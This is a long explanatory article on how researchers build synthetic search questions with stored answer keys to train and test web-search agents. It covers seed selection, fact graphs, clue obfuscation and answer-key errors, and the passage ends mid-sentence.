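# Building search tasks for AI agents with answers known in advance, and whether the training carries over to real requests

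## What it means for an agent task to have a known answer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching, opening web pages and reasoning about what it finds. OpenAI and Google both sell one called Deep Research. Developers train such agents largely on artificial questions. A builder (sometimes a person, more often a program) picks a fact, writes a question that leads to it, and stores the fact as the answer key, which a grader compares with the agent's response. The answer is "known" because the builder has it before anyone tries the question.

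### The search loop

Many search agents follow a scheme called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a typical version from Alibaba. Its agent has two tools. One sends queries to a search engine and returns ten results for each, with titles, snippets and addresses. The other opens pages and summarizes them with respect to a goal the agent states in the call. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer instead of using a tool. The whole record of thoughts, actions and results is called a trajectory.

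*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example. The question is in what city and state the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. A model trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained to search looked up the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb itself, although it already had the answer.

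### Why training needs a cheap grade

A trajectory is of little use for training unless someone can tell whether it succeeded. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories, usually those of a stronger model, and the developer wants it to imitate only the good ones. Li and colleagues threw out every trajectory that did not end in the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so every attempt needs a grade.

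That adds up quickly. Jin and colleagues trained for 500 steps with a batch of 512, which comes to about 256,000 graded attempts, and this was a small run on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nobody is going to read 256,000 trajectories. Their reward was therefore a string comparison:

$$r(x, y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the trajectory, $a_{\text{pred}}$ the agent's final answer and $a_{\text{gold}}$ the answer key. EM stands for exact match. The reward is 1 if the two answers match, ignoring trivial differences such as case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It does not directly score the quality of the searches or the soundness of the reasoning. The team chose not to train a second neural network for scoring, partly because of the cost and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

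Easy grading doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. An agent that finds the correct answer then scores 0, while one that gives the builder's wrong answer scores 1, and nothing else in such a simple reward can correct the error.

### Building a question is easier than answering it

The trainer needs hard questions with trustworthy answers. Builders start with an answer and write a hard question for it, so they don't have to solve the question themselves.

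Take an invented example. The builder starts from a novel, *The Salt Ledger*, and collects four facts about it:

1. It came out in 1934.
2. Its author, Ines Varga, had trained as a pharmacist.
3. Its Portuguese translator, Rui Teles, later became mayor of a small town.
4. The 1951 film of the book, *White Harbour*, has an island as its only location.

Each fact is a click or two away from a page about the novel, and collecting all four might take a quarter of an hour. The builder then removes the names, loosens the details and hands over this:

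> Someone who had trained in a health profession wrote a novel between the world wars. One of its translators later headed a town's government. The film of the book has an island as its only location. What is the novel's title?

The agent has no name to search for. Suppose 40,000 novels fit the first clue, 600 of those had authors with the right training, and five of the 600 had a translator who went into local government. Only one of the five was also made into a film set on an island. No web page lists novels by their translators' later careers, so the agent has to propose candidates, look them up and discard nearly all of them. But once someone suggests *The Salt Ledger*, a few searches will confirm it.

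Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *FORT-Searcher*. A question expresses a set of clues $C$, each of which is a test that a candidate passes or fails. $\mathrm{Ans}(C)$ is the set of candidates that pass every test. The question identifies its target when $\mathrm{Ans}(C) = \{y^*\}$, where $y^*$ is the answer key. The agent has the question and a search engine but never sees the network of facts the builder worked from.

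Because the builder chose tests that $y^*$ passes, $y^*$ is certain to be in $\mathrm{Ans}(C)$, provided the source facts are right. But it may not be the only member. Some other interwar novel by a nurse or a dentist may fit all four clues, and ruling that out means searching forwards from the clues, the hard direction that the builder worked backwards to avoid.

Checking a proposed answer can take an agent far fewer tool calls than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted tool calls on a random sample of 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, averaged 75.3 calls to look for an answer and 18.0 to check a proposed one. A second model, K2, averaged 27.8 and 11.2. On GAIA, an easier set of questions for general assistants, K2 needed 6.2 calls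 to solve and 5.8 to check. The advantage of checking over solving seems to grow with the difficulty of the question. If anything, the BrowseComp figures understate it, since these agents tended to stop early and got most of the questions wrong.

Those 18 calls were needed to check an answer against the web without already knowing the correct one. A trainer who has the correct answer needs even less effort, because comparing two strings takes no searches. Plenty of useful work is not this easy to check. Zeng and colleagues mention computer code, which can be fairly easy to write and very hard to certify as free of security holes.

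### From linked paragraphs to inverted questions

Researchers were collecting multi-hop questions before there were search agents. A multi-hop question needs several facts, and finding one depends on having found another. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 112,779 questions from paid crowd workers, most of them meant to be multi-hop. For most of the set, the team showed a worker the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles connected by a hyperlink and asked for a question that required both. One example in the paper is a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to work out that this is Thom Yorke before looking for his birth date.

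The worker could see the answer while writing the question, so producing the answer key took no extra work here either. But the team set aside 18,089 of the questions because most of those could be answered from a single paragraph.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler leak. One HotpotQA question is about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A system is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first. But only one person in the paragraphs supplied with the question is best known for a satirical novel, so a system can skip that step and still answer correctly.

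A good multi-hop question should be harder to answer by guessing the last step than by working through the whole chain. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability $p$, so it completes a chain of $k$ steps with probability at most $p^k$. Suppose it can also guess the last step, without the earlier ones, with probability $r$. The question then needs $r < p^k$. For $p = 0.9$ and $k = 4$, $p^k$ is about 66%, so if $r$ is 70%, guessing succeeds more often than working through the chain. Adding steps widens this gap because it lowers $p^k$ and leaves $r$ unchanged.

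Trivedi and colleagues combined existing one-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. They dropped a pair whenever a trained model could answer the second question with the first answer blanked out. One of the remaining questions asks what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling.

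MuSiQue and HotpotQA are now outdated as tests of search. MuSiQue and one of HotpotQA's two test settings supply the relevant paragraphs along with some distracting ones. A reader can also tell from a question's wording where to begin and what to look up next. Li and colleagues estimate that an agent typically needs only one or two rounds of the loop to answer such questions.

BrowseComp, which researchers at OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions that the agent must answer by searching the open web instead of a supplied text. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describe how people wrote the questions. The writer started with the answer, such as a person or a place, and added properties until, as far as the writer could tell, nothing else had all of them. One question asks for a short-lived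 television series of the 1990s in which one actor was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent more than thirty years in law enforcement.

The writer then had to show that the question was hard. Up to five simple searches had to fail to find the answer. Models available at the time, including an early version of Deep Research, also had to fail. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer had to add criteria to make the question harder.

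All of these tests measure difficulty. They don't establish that the answer is unique, and the one involving models becomes outdated. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one recent model, given four tries at each question and no search tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp correctly at least once. LiveBrowseComp keeps BrowseComp's general plan but tightens the rules. The answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question, three people must each fail to find it within 30 minutes, and at least one clue must rely on a fact from the 90 days before the questions were written.

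### Three levels of task

People wrote BrowseComp by hand for testing. Training requires many more questions, so builders used programs to automate the backwards method. Li and colleagues were among those who did so in 2025. To explain what kind of task they wanted, they sorted search tasks into three levels, based on how uncertain the agent is at the start and how hard that uncertainty is to reduce.

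A Level 1 task takes one lookup, such as finding the year a named novel came out, or none if the model can answer from memory. A Level 2 task is a clear chain of steps, like the Radiohead question. Uncertainty may be high at the start and the chain may be long, but each step makes the next one obvious. A Level 3 task has many vague, interconnected clues and no set path to the answer. *The Salt Ledger* is a small example. A task with ten obvious steps is still Level 2, because length alone does not make a task Level 3.

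The open agents of mid-2025 scored close to zero on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues hypothesized that this was because the agents' training data stopped at Level 2, which was a reasonable hypothesis to build on. One of their Level 3 questions describes an early Christian hymn whose writer died around the middle of the fifth century. A scientific record of past environmental conditions ends in the year the writer died, and the agent must name that record. The stored answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450. The team judged that human researchers could not answer such questions within two hours.

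Their other printed example asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, with a melody by a composer who trained in western Colombia. The stored answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which seems wrong. An agent that worked out the correct piece would score 0 under exact match. The reliability of a known answer depends on the process that stored it, and here that process seems to have failed on a question the team chose to display.

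Tasks of this kind now make up a large share of the tasks used to train agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 50,275 search tasks for reinforcement learning, about 59% of the total. The rest are 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 that involve running code to solve problems in mathematics, logic and data science, and 4,417 general tasks such as planning a trip under a budget. The search tasks use a real search engine, but a program wrote the questions, starting from obscure entities, and none came from a conversation with a user. DeepSeek also added some requests without a fixed answer, which a model scores against a list of criteria, "to better reflect real-world usage".

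*Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on training agents, describes open search datasets as mostly short-answer questions that provide limited supervision for exploring broadly and combining evidence. Does practice at finding one stored answer also make an agent better at what people ask for, such as a research report or a recommendation, where many different responses could serve well?

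## Choosing an answer and linking facts to it

A builder begins with a seed, the entity or document from which a program starts searching for facts. The seed is often also the answer, as in the example of *The Salt Ledger*, but it does not have to be. One pipeline started from the Brazilian national football team and produced a question whose answer is the minute in which a player scored a goal.

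### Picking a seed

Most builders look for long-tail entities, meaning people, places and works that few pages mention. A model is unlikely to be able to answer questions about them from memory, so it has to search. Li and colleagues start WebSailor's graphs from rare entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

An obscure entity usually has few facts to link to, because few pages mention it. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, 2026) favours entities with few links to and from others, but also checks what surrounds them. It takes several random walks from each candidate and ranks the candidate higher if the walks keep reaching varied, well-connected material. It also sets quotas by subject so that the seeds don't cluster in a few popular areas. The ideal seed is obscure but has well-documented neighbours, such as a forgotten novel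 whose translator held public office.

Link counts measure an entity's fame, but what matters is whether a particular model can answer questions about it without searching. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) proposes choosing entities by how familiar they are to the teacher, the stronger model that supplies the trajectories for fine-tuning. If the teacher can answer from memory, its trajectory contains little real searching. The program makes this choice when it picks the seed and each time it adds a neighbour.

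Some builders include famous seeds as well as obscure ones. For *ORBIT*, Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 15 subjects, from sports to law, and had OpenAI's Deep Research list at least 100 Wikipedia categories for each, both common and obscure. They used the titles of the pages in those categories as seeds. Famous seeds make the questions somewhat easier, but they are closer to what people look up.

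A seed can also be a document. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from pages in a fixed offline collection, which includes airline job advertisements, rail-safety news and a report of a boxing match. Much of this would never appear in Wikidata. With a fixed collection, the builder doesn't need to run live searches and the pages stay the same between training runs, but they include nothing published after the day they were collected.

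For newer facts, the builder has to search the live web, perhaps starting from trending topics. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of recent knowledge, accepts only fresh evidence, and its question-writing agent searches again if it has collected too little. A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training, so questions about recent events are difficult even when the events are famous. But recent facts change, so an answer key may be wrong within a few months.

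None of these seeds begins with something a person wanted to know, but the Huawei team built a separate set that does. It put a search agent online, collected the questions people typed, had annotators keep the ones that required real searching, and gave those to a model as examples for writing more. A typical question in this style is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games. That question doesn't centre on a fact, so it can't be built by starting from one and working backwards.

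The builder must also decide what kind of answer to use. Short answers suit exact-match grading, and those in ORBIT average about 3.5 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A model that writes questions tends to repeat the same kinds of answer, but Thakur and colleagues found that changing the example question in the prompt kept it from always choosing a year or a number.

### Chains, trees and cycles

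The way the facts connect matters as much as how many there are. Suppose *The Salt Ledger* belongs to a slightly larger invented world of six entities:

1. Ines Varga, a trained pharmacist, wrote *The Salt Ledger*.
2. Rui Teles, later a mayor, translated it into Portuguese.
3. *White Harbour* is the film of the novel.
4. Marta Lind directed *White Harbour*, her only film.
5. Lind founded the Orsk Film School.

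A builder can turn part of this into a chain:

> The founder of the Orsk Film School directed only one film. Which novel was its source?

The agent looks up the school and finds Lind, looks up Lind and finds *White Harbour*, then looks up the film and finds the novel. Each lookup leads straight to the next, so this is a Level 2 task.

The same graph also gives an intersection question, with the same answer:

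> Which novel had an author who trained as a pharmacist, a Portuguese translator who became a mayor, and a film version whose director founded a film school?

Here the agent has no name to search for. Each of the three clues matches a set of novels, and only *The Salt Ledger* matches all three. The agent can start with any clue but has to check its candidates against the other two.

This second question is shaped like a tree whose branches meet only at the answer. The film branch is two steps long because it goes through the director. An agent can work on each branch separately and compare the results at the end.

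To make a cycle, the builder needs one more fact. Let Varga have taught at the Orsk Film School. The novel, the film, its director, her school and the author now form a ring:

> Which novel's author taught at a film school founded by the director of the novel's film?

The agent can't settle any part of this separately. If it suspects a particular school, it has to find the founder, her film and the film's source, then check whether the source's author taught at that school. If not, it starts again with another school.

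In the standard computer science analysis, if a tree has $n$ unknowns and each has up to $d$ candidates, a program can solve it in roughly $n d^2$ comparisons by working inwards from the tips. A single ring can multiply that by up to $d$, because the program has to fix one unknown, go all the way round, and then try the next value. A search agent doesn't compare complete lists, so this suggests that a ring makes the search harder, but not by how much. A ring also helps the builder, because the fact that closes it is an extra test for every false candidate, which makes a second correct answer less likely.

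Shape isn't everything, since some links narrow the field far more than others. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark made from about 7.62 million English Wikipedia pages and the 265 million links between them, has a measure for this. The search space of a link from $A$ to $B$ is the set of entities that have the same type as $A$ and also link to $B$:

$$\{e : \mathrm{type}(e) = \mathrm{type}(A) \text{ and } e \to B\}$$

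If $A$ is a novel, thousands of novels might qualify when $B$ is the page on the Portuguese language, but there may be only one when $B$ is the page on Rui Teles. In LoHoSearch, the difficulty of a tree comes mainly from large search spaces, and cycles add constraints between entities.

### Building the graph first

WebSailor builds a graph before writing any question. A program browses the web for text about the rare seed, and a model extracts related entities and the relations between them. The program then picks an existing entity at random, looks for a new entity to attach to it, and repeats. Picking at random makes the graph branch, whereas always extending the newest entity would produce a chain.

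Next, the program takes a small connected piece of the graph, called a subgraph, and a model writes a question and answer from it. One graph can supply a great many questions. There are about 2.6 billion ways to choose eight of a graph's 60 relations, although many of those selections are disconnected.

This method has a bias. If every new entity arrives with a single link to an old one, the result is a tree, however randomly it grew. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, therefore also search for links between entities that are already in the graph, which creates cycles. (Another team, Deng and colleagues, begins with small cycles that it has collected from Wikidata in advance.)

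In the first version, the WebSailor team tried to enumerate all the possible structures with a given number of relations, but the denser graph has far too many. The new version takes random walks through the graph, keeps connected pieces from them, and uses the Weisfeiler-Leman test to make sure the pieces differ in shape. The test repeatedly labels each entity according to its neighbours' labels. If two pieces end up with different sets of labels, they must have different shapes.

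The team also varied the answer's position in the subgraph. A star, for example, has one entity in the middle and three around it. If the middle one is the answer, the agent has to find the entity that fits all three clues. If an outer one is the answer, the agent identifies the middle entity from the other two clues and then looks up one more fact. WebSailor-V2 counts these structural roles in each shape and spreads its questions evenly across them.

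Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, object to collecting facts first and writing the question afterwards. A model may misread the structure of the facts it receives, they argue, so that the question demands different reasoning from what the builder intended, or the answer is wrong. They write the question in set notation first and let that determine which facts to collect. For a relation $R$ and a set $V$, they define

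$$R(V) = \{u : (u,v) \in R \text{ or } (v,u) \in R \text{ for some } v \in V\}$$

If $R$ is "born in", then $R(\{1934\})$ is everyone born in 1934. An intersection of such sets expresses several conditions at once. A union expresses a loose condition, such as playing for a club in 2004 or 2005. The set $V$ may itself be unknown, with conditions of its own. In this notation the intersection question about the novel is

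$$T = R_{\text{wrote}}(P) \cap R_{\text{translated}}(M) \cap R_{\text{filmed as}}(F)$$

where $P$ is the set of people who trained as pharmacists, $M$ the set of Portuguese translators who became mayors, and $F$ the set of films whose directors founded film schools.

Tao and colleagues took random walks through an offline copy of Wikipedia and had a model write simple questions from the pages along the way. An agent attempted each question five times, and the team kept the roughly 18,000 it answered correctly at least once. A second agent then made these questions harder by replacing each named thing at a question's outer edge with a smaller question. For example, "directed by Marta Lind" might become "directed by the founder of the Orsk Film School". The final answer stays the same. The second agent worked only at the outer edge because an agent could use a named thing near the answer to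 skip the rest of the question.

A weakness of this step is that the agent checks only whether the thing it replaced is the right type of answer to the smaller question, not whether it is the correct answer or the only one. If the Orsk Film School had two founders and each had made a film, the question could have a second answer that the answer key doesn't include.

In the paper's own illustration, the task is to find players born in the 1990s who appeared in the 2004–05 season for an East German football team founded in 1966, but the formula beside it gives the founding year as 1996. Anyone born in the 1990s was 15 or younger that season, so the two players named in the answer look wrong. They may have been included because the formula takes birth years from 1900 to 1999. Formal notation didn't prevent these errors, though they may be limited to this illustration and not appear in the dataset.

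Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, also treat a question as an intersection of sets, and they always build trees. Their dataset is called InfoSeek. A question $x$ has direct constraints $c_i$ and sub-questions $y_j$, and its answer is

$$H(x) = \bigcap_i S(c_i) \cap \bigcap_j H(y_j)$$

where $S(c_i)$ is the set of entities that satisfy $c_i$. This needs a charitable reading. If $y_j$ asks for a film director, then $H(y_j)$ contains a director, and no novel is a director. What belongs in the intersection is the set of novels connected to that director in the right way, which is what WebShaper's $R(V)$ expresses.

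Two agents build each InfoSeek tree, whose root is the final answer. A planner decides where the tree should grow, and a browser gets the facts from the relevant page. The browser can make the tree deeper by following a hyperlink to a new entity. It can also give an existing entity several facts that together identify it, so that the question doesn't have to name it. The planner stops when the tree is complex enough and every entity has enough facts.

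Xia and colleagues name two ways this can fail. A question is underdetermined if more than one answer fits, and overdetermined if one or a few of its clues are enough to identify the answer, making the rest unnecessary. One of their examples describes Alan Turing as someone who got a doctorate from Princeton in 1938, was born in London and graduated from Cambridge, but the Princeton clue is nearly enough to identify him. To avoid this, the browser picks facts so that no clue's set of candidates lies entirely inside another's. That rules out a clue with exactly one candidate, but a clue with two candidates can still get through.

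### Starting from documents

Instead of growing a graph, a builder can look for two or more documents that belong together. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HopWeaver*, draw a document at random and have a model choose a bridge entity, something in the text that might also connect to another document. The model writes a search query about it. The program then scores each document $d$ that comes back:

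$$\text{score}(d) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d) - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{sim}(d,d_s) - \lambda_3 \max_{d' \in S}\mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d_s$ the original document, $S$ the set of documents already chosen, and sim a measure of similarity. The weights $\lambda$ balance the three terms. A good document is relevant to the query but unlike the original, because a page that repeats the original adds no second step to the question.

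The model then writes two simple questions. The first comes from the original document, and its answer is the bridge entity. The second mentions the bridge entity and asks for something that only the new document contains. If the bridge is Marta Lind, the questions might be "Who founded the Orsk Film School?" and "Which novel did Marta Lind film?" The model combines them into one question that doesn't name her. If that doesn't work, it tries the next document.

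Shen and colleagues also produce comparison questions. A model extracts three to five facts about an entity, such as a date or a size, finds a similar entity with the same kind of fact, and writes a question about which has the higher value. These questions are easy to generate, but an agent that guesses between the two entities will be right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence of good searching.

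TRACE takes nearly the opposite approach to retrieval. For each starting document, called the anchor, the program collects the most similar documents above a threshold and gives them all to a model. The model has to write a hard question, its answer and a chain of reasoning that needs at least two of the documents. The question must be impossible to answer if any of these needed documents is left out. A program checks that the reasoning cites at least two different addresses, and another model rejects the question if one of the cited documents is redundant. The question-writing model then receives the reason for the rejection and gets a limited number of further attempts.

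The model chooses from five templates:

- identify an unnamed entity, then find one of its attributes in another document
- find the one entity that meets conditions from different documents
- count the members of a set
- compare two entities without naming them
- work back from a product or work to its creator

One of the resulting questions starts from a rail-safety conference in the early 2010s, moves to a police-led plan for preventing suicides on the railways, and ends with a later partnership update. It asks who managed the industry's prevention programme, and the answer is Ian Stevens. The question includes an instruction to follow the trail from one document to the next, as do several others in the paper. These questions are arguably closer to the Level 2 chains described earlier than to Level 3, however many documents they require.

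A pipeline can also combine graph and document methods. *OpenSeeker* (2026) describes one that starts with a web page and the pages connected to it by hyperlinks, extracts a small graph of entities from them, and writes the question from that graph.

### Letting an agent explore

Growing a graph by rule requires many decisions about which entity to expand next and when to stop. In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave those decisions to a model. They give it a seed from Wikipedia and three example questions from BrowseComp, and tell it to search and browse until it can write a hard question. The record of what the model has read serves the purpose of a graph, so no program maintains one.

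Their football example shows how far such an agent can get from its starting topic. It started with the Brazilian national team and reached a 1950 World Cup match that still holds the tournament's attendance record. The referee of that match was chairman of Southampton 26 years later, when the club beat Manchester United in the FA Cup final. The finished question asks in what minute the winning goal was scored, and the stored answer is the 83rd. A simple rule for expanding a graph would be unlikely to connect the match to the referee's later career.

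This freedom leaves the builder with less control over the resulting questions. DeepSeek, which generated its search tasks with an agent of this kind, added settings that let the builder control how far the agent follows a line of facts (depth) and how widely it branches (breadth). Other agents then attempted the questions, and a checking agent discarded the unsuitable ones.

A builder can also combine agent exploration with a graph. *GRADS* (2026) does this by splitting the work between agents. During exploration, one agent records each claim and its evidence in a graph. It is told to build every structure the evidence supports, without aiming for a particular depth. A separate selector then chooses which part of the graph becomes the task, and so sets the difficulty.

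The Huawei team's agent likewise records each relation and its source. It then looks for gaps, such as an entity with hardly any links or a series of events with a step missing, and searches for what would fill them. The team ranks pieces of the finished graph by how densely connected, deep and wide they are, and by how widely their evidence is spread across sources. Measuring the spread makes sense because even a complicated graph is easy to search if one web page contains all of it. But the published formula divides the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean. Six facts split evenly between three sources score 0, while a split of four, one and one scores about 0.71. High scores therefore indicate concentrated evidence, so unless the ranking reverses the scores, it favors the opposite of what the team says it wants.

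### Cost, wrong answer keys and difficulty

Graph methods can be cheap. Xia and colleagues report spending $571.80 on 52,138 questions, or about 1.1 cents each, and attribute the low cost to simple rules for following hyperlinks and extracting facts. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) reports a more demanding pipeline based on Wikidata. It turned 20,000 seeds into 6,588 finished questions, using an average of about 17.5 model calls for each finished question. Roughly three quarters of the calls went into expanding simple questions backwards into harder ones.

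Document methods avoid live searching but require repeated attempts. TRACE, for example, generates several candidates for each anchor and keeps the best. Exploration probably takes the most work, because an agent has to start a new search for every question.

In ORBIT, Thakur and colleagues tried to explore on almost no budget. They automated a web browser to type prompts into DeepSeek's public chat site with search turned on. Each prompt contained a seed and asked for a question with a short answer. One of the resulting questions asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a phone's messaging app, whose hero has a malfunctioning face. The answer is 86 minutes, the length of *The Emoji Movie*. The team paid no API fees and DeepSeek bore the computing cost, but collecting 44,100 questions took two to three months, at roughly 500 to 700 a day.

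More than half of the questions the agent wrote for ORBIT failed a check. The team first had the same chat model check every clue against the web, and 27,100 questions passed. Two other models then tried to work out the answers from the saved web pages, after which 19,790 questions remained. But when the researchers reviewed 400 to 500 of the rejected questions by hand, they accepted 210. If that sample was at all typical, the checks discarded many good questions along with the bad ones.

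Graphs fail differently, because errors accumulate across relations. If each relation is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, a question that uses eight relations has about an 85% chance of containing no errors. A false relation doesn't always make the answer key wrong, but it can leave a question with conditions that nothing meets. Merging two people who share a name does similar damage, and becomes more likely as a graph combines more sources.

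When builders start from documents, they have a text that states each fact, so simple factual errors should be rarer. The greater danger is that the question has a second correct answer outside those documents. TRACE has a model derive the answer independently, which is a good check, but the model sees only the question and the source documents, so it can't find such an answer.

Graphs offer the most direct control over difficulty, since a program can count entities and links, but it is less clear how well those counts predict difficulty. Xia and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, failed on 88.1% of questions with three entities and 94.1% of those with seven or more. They call this a strong correlation, but the rise is small and only 269 questions had seven or more entities. The test also prompted the model to reason step by step, not to search, so the results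 reflect what the model could remember more than how hard the searching was.

Liu and colleagues ran a more useful comparison. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, search tools and questions from several datasets. It answered 67.4% of WebShaper's questions correctly and 35.0% of WebSailor's, although it took about the same number of turns on both (8.4 and 8.2). WebSailor's questions may be harder. Some of the gap may also come from wrong answer keys, such as the Paris street stored as the name of a piece of South American music. Accuracy alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

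The easiest set was WebExplorer's first drafts. Sonnet 4 answered 86.6% of them correctly, even though they drew on several websites. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overly specific clues. The football question mentioned a record attendance and a goalscorer who died at 44, and an agent can search for either one directly.

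## Rewording the facts so that they cannot be looked up

Builders obfuscate clues by replacing names, dates and numbers with true but vaguer descriptions, so that an agent can't type a clue straight into a search engine. For example, the novel *The Salt Ledger* came out in 1934, but the question about it gives the date only as "between the world wars". A page about the book gives the year but probably doesn't contain that phrase, and a search for the phrase brings up thousands of pages about other things.

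For WebSailor, Li and colleagues have a model turn a piece of the graph into a question and make the facts vaguer as it writes. A date becomes "in the early 2010s", the founder of an institution becomes someone with the initial F, and a company's exact market share becomes "less than 1%". The model also makes the relations between entities vaguer. Some of the questions took o3, a strong OpenAI model at the time, up to 40 tool calls.

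### Five ways to reword a clue

Deng and colleagues first remove the names of the intermediate entities, so that the question mentions only "the artist" or "the institution". A model then picks one of five transformations for each remaining name or number, depending on its type, how distinctive it is and its role in the question. The examples below are theirs. The last column adds a rough count of the values that fit each replacement.

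| Transformation | Original | Replacement | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category generalization | Harvard University | an Ivy League university | 8 |
| Range relaxation | 1863 | the second half of the nineteenth century | 50 |
| Description by a secondary attribute | September 9 | a date whose month and day use the same number | 12 |
| Arithmetic encoding | 17,921 | a five-digit prime whose digits sum to 20 | about 700 |
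| Contrastive exclusion | Canada | a North American country that does not border Mexico | about 20 |

A clue can be hard to search for and still fit only a few answers. If the builder had changed September 9 to "a day in September", 30 dates would fit, and the agent could still put the month into a query. Only 12 dates have the same number for month and day, but that description gives the agent nothing useful to type, though a patient agent could try all 12. It is more useful than the month for checking a candidate but less useful for finding one. Ranges and categories are usually less useful than the exact value for both, because they hide that value and let in more candidates.

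Some rewordings hide very little. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a paper on training search agents, has a similar list of strategies, and one of its examples changes "won the Nobel Prize twice" to "more than once". Only the Red Cross has won more than two, so the new wording adds only one candidate. Another example hides more by replacing Steve Jobs with a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with S. The list also includes deleting a clue if it makes the answer trivial. The model is instructed to start with the condition that narrows down the answer most, and to avoid subjective phrasing.

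To describe something without naming it, a model needs other facts about it. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) build Chinese medical search tasks at Alibaba, using a model that searches for background on an entity before replacing its name. Depending on the type of entity, the model replaces a place with a description of its function, a person with an occupation or a relationship to someone else, and a medical term with its symptoms or underlying pathology. The medical replacements may be the most natural in this section, since patients often know their symptoms but not the name of the disease.

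### Rewriting in rounds

A builder can't easily tell in advance how much obfuscation a question needs, so several teams do it in rounds. Liu and colleagues give a model the WebExplorer draft, its answer and the full record of the exploration that produced it. The model may keep searching while it rewrites. In each of up to five rounds it can do three things:

1. remove a description, especially where several descriptions each lead to the answer
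2. make a date, place or name vaguer
3. look for a different description to replace a named entity

The answer never changes. Liu and colleagues call this long-to-short rewriting. Earlier methods instead made questions harder by adding information each time, which tended to make them long and unnatural.

After the final round, the football question no longer includes the record attendance, and it refers to the World Cup that had no knockout final. Manchester United has become a "First Division giant". The goalscorer's age at death is also gone, but the model added that the club he supported as a child had rejected him. The final version is about 30% shorter than the draft.

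The rewriting also distorted a fact. The referee was chairman of the winning club, but in the new question he "guided" it to victory, which would lead most readers to look for a manager. Each replacement is supposed to be true, but this one is only loosely true. Small shifts like this can add up over five rounds of paraphrase.

Across the dataset, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 86.6% on the drafts to 67.1% on the rewritten questions, while its average number of turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewritten questions need more reasoning and exploration. That is probably true of many of the questions, since the model took more turns. But its failure rate more than doubled while its turns rose by only a quarter, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from questions that became ambiguous. The rewriting model was prompted to keep each answer unique,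 so it had to judge whether it had made its own clues too vague.

MiniMax, a Chinese company whose researchers also worked on WebExplorer, uses a different stopping rule. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), its report on a family of open models, describes a method called guide-and-rewrite. A program repeatedly rewrites a seed question and obscures the entities it depends on, until the task is hard enough to separate strong agents from weak ones. The company can stop early to get easy tasks for practising basic retrieval, or continue until the task needs many steps and several sources.

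This is a better rule than rewriting until models fail, because when every agent fails, the builder can't tell whether the question is hard or broken. If a strong agent reaches the stored answer and a weak one doesn't, that is some evidence that the clues lead to the answer. But the strong agent may have recognized the answer from memory, or the stored answer may be only one of several valid ones. MiniMax guards against answers from memory by specifying the evidence each task requires and accepting a trajectory only if its answer rests on evidence the agent retrieved.

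Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) rewrite more selectively in *Glasseek*. An agent attempts each finished question without seeing the answer. If it succeeds in fewer than a set number of turns, a second agent examines the successful path and weakens or replaces the clues that were easy to search. The other clues can stay as they are, which should preserve the uniqueness of the answer better than blurring every clue.

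### How much vagueness a question can take

Pang and colleagues write down what they want from a set of clues. Let $t$ be the intended answer and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of candidates that fit clue $i$. Then

$$|\mathcal{C}_i| \geq \tau \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \bigcap_i \mathcal{C}_i = \{t\}$$

where $\tau$ is a minimum number of candidates. Every clue has to fit many candidates by itself, and all of them together must fit only one. Obfuscation helps with the first condition and endangers the second. (The team also adds some distractors, clues that are true of the answer but fit even more candidates. They give the agent plausible directions to search in without doing much to identify anything.)

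A rough calculation shows how quickly the second condition can fail. Suppose there are $N$ other candidates, and clue $i$ fits a fraction $f_i$ of them, independently of the other clues. The expected number of false matches, meaning other candidates that pass every clue, is
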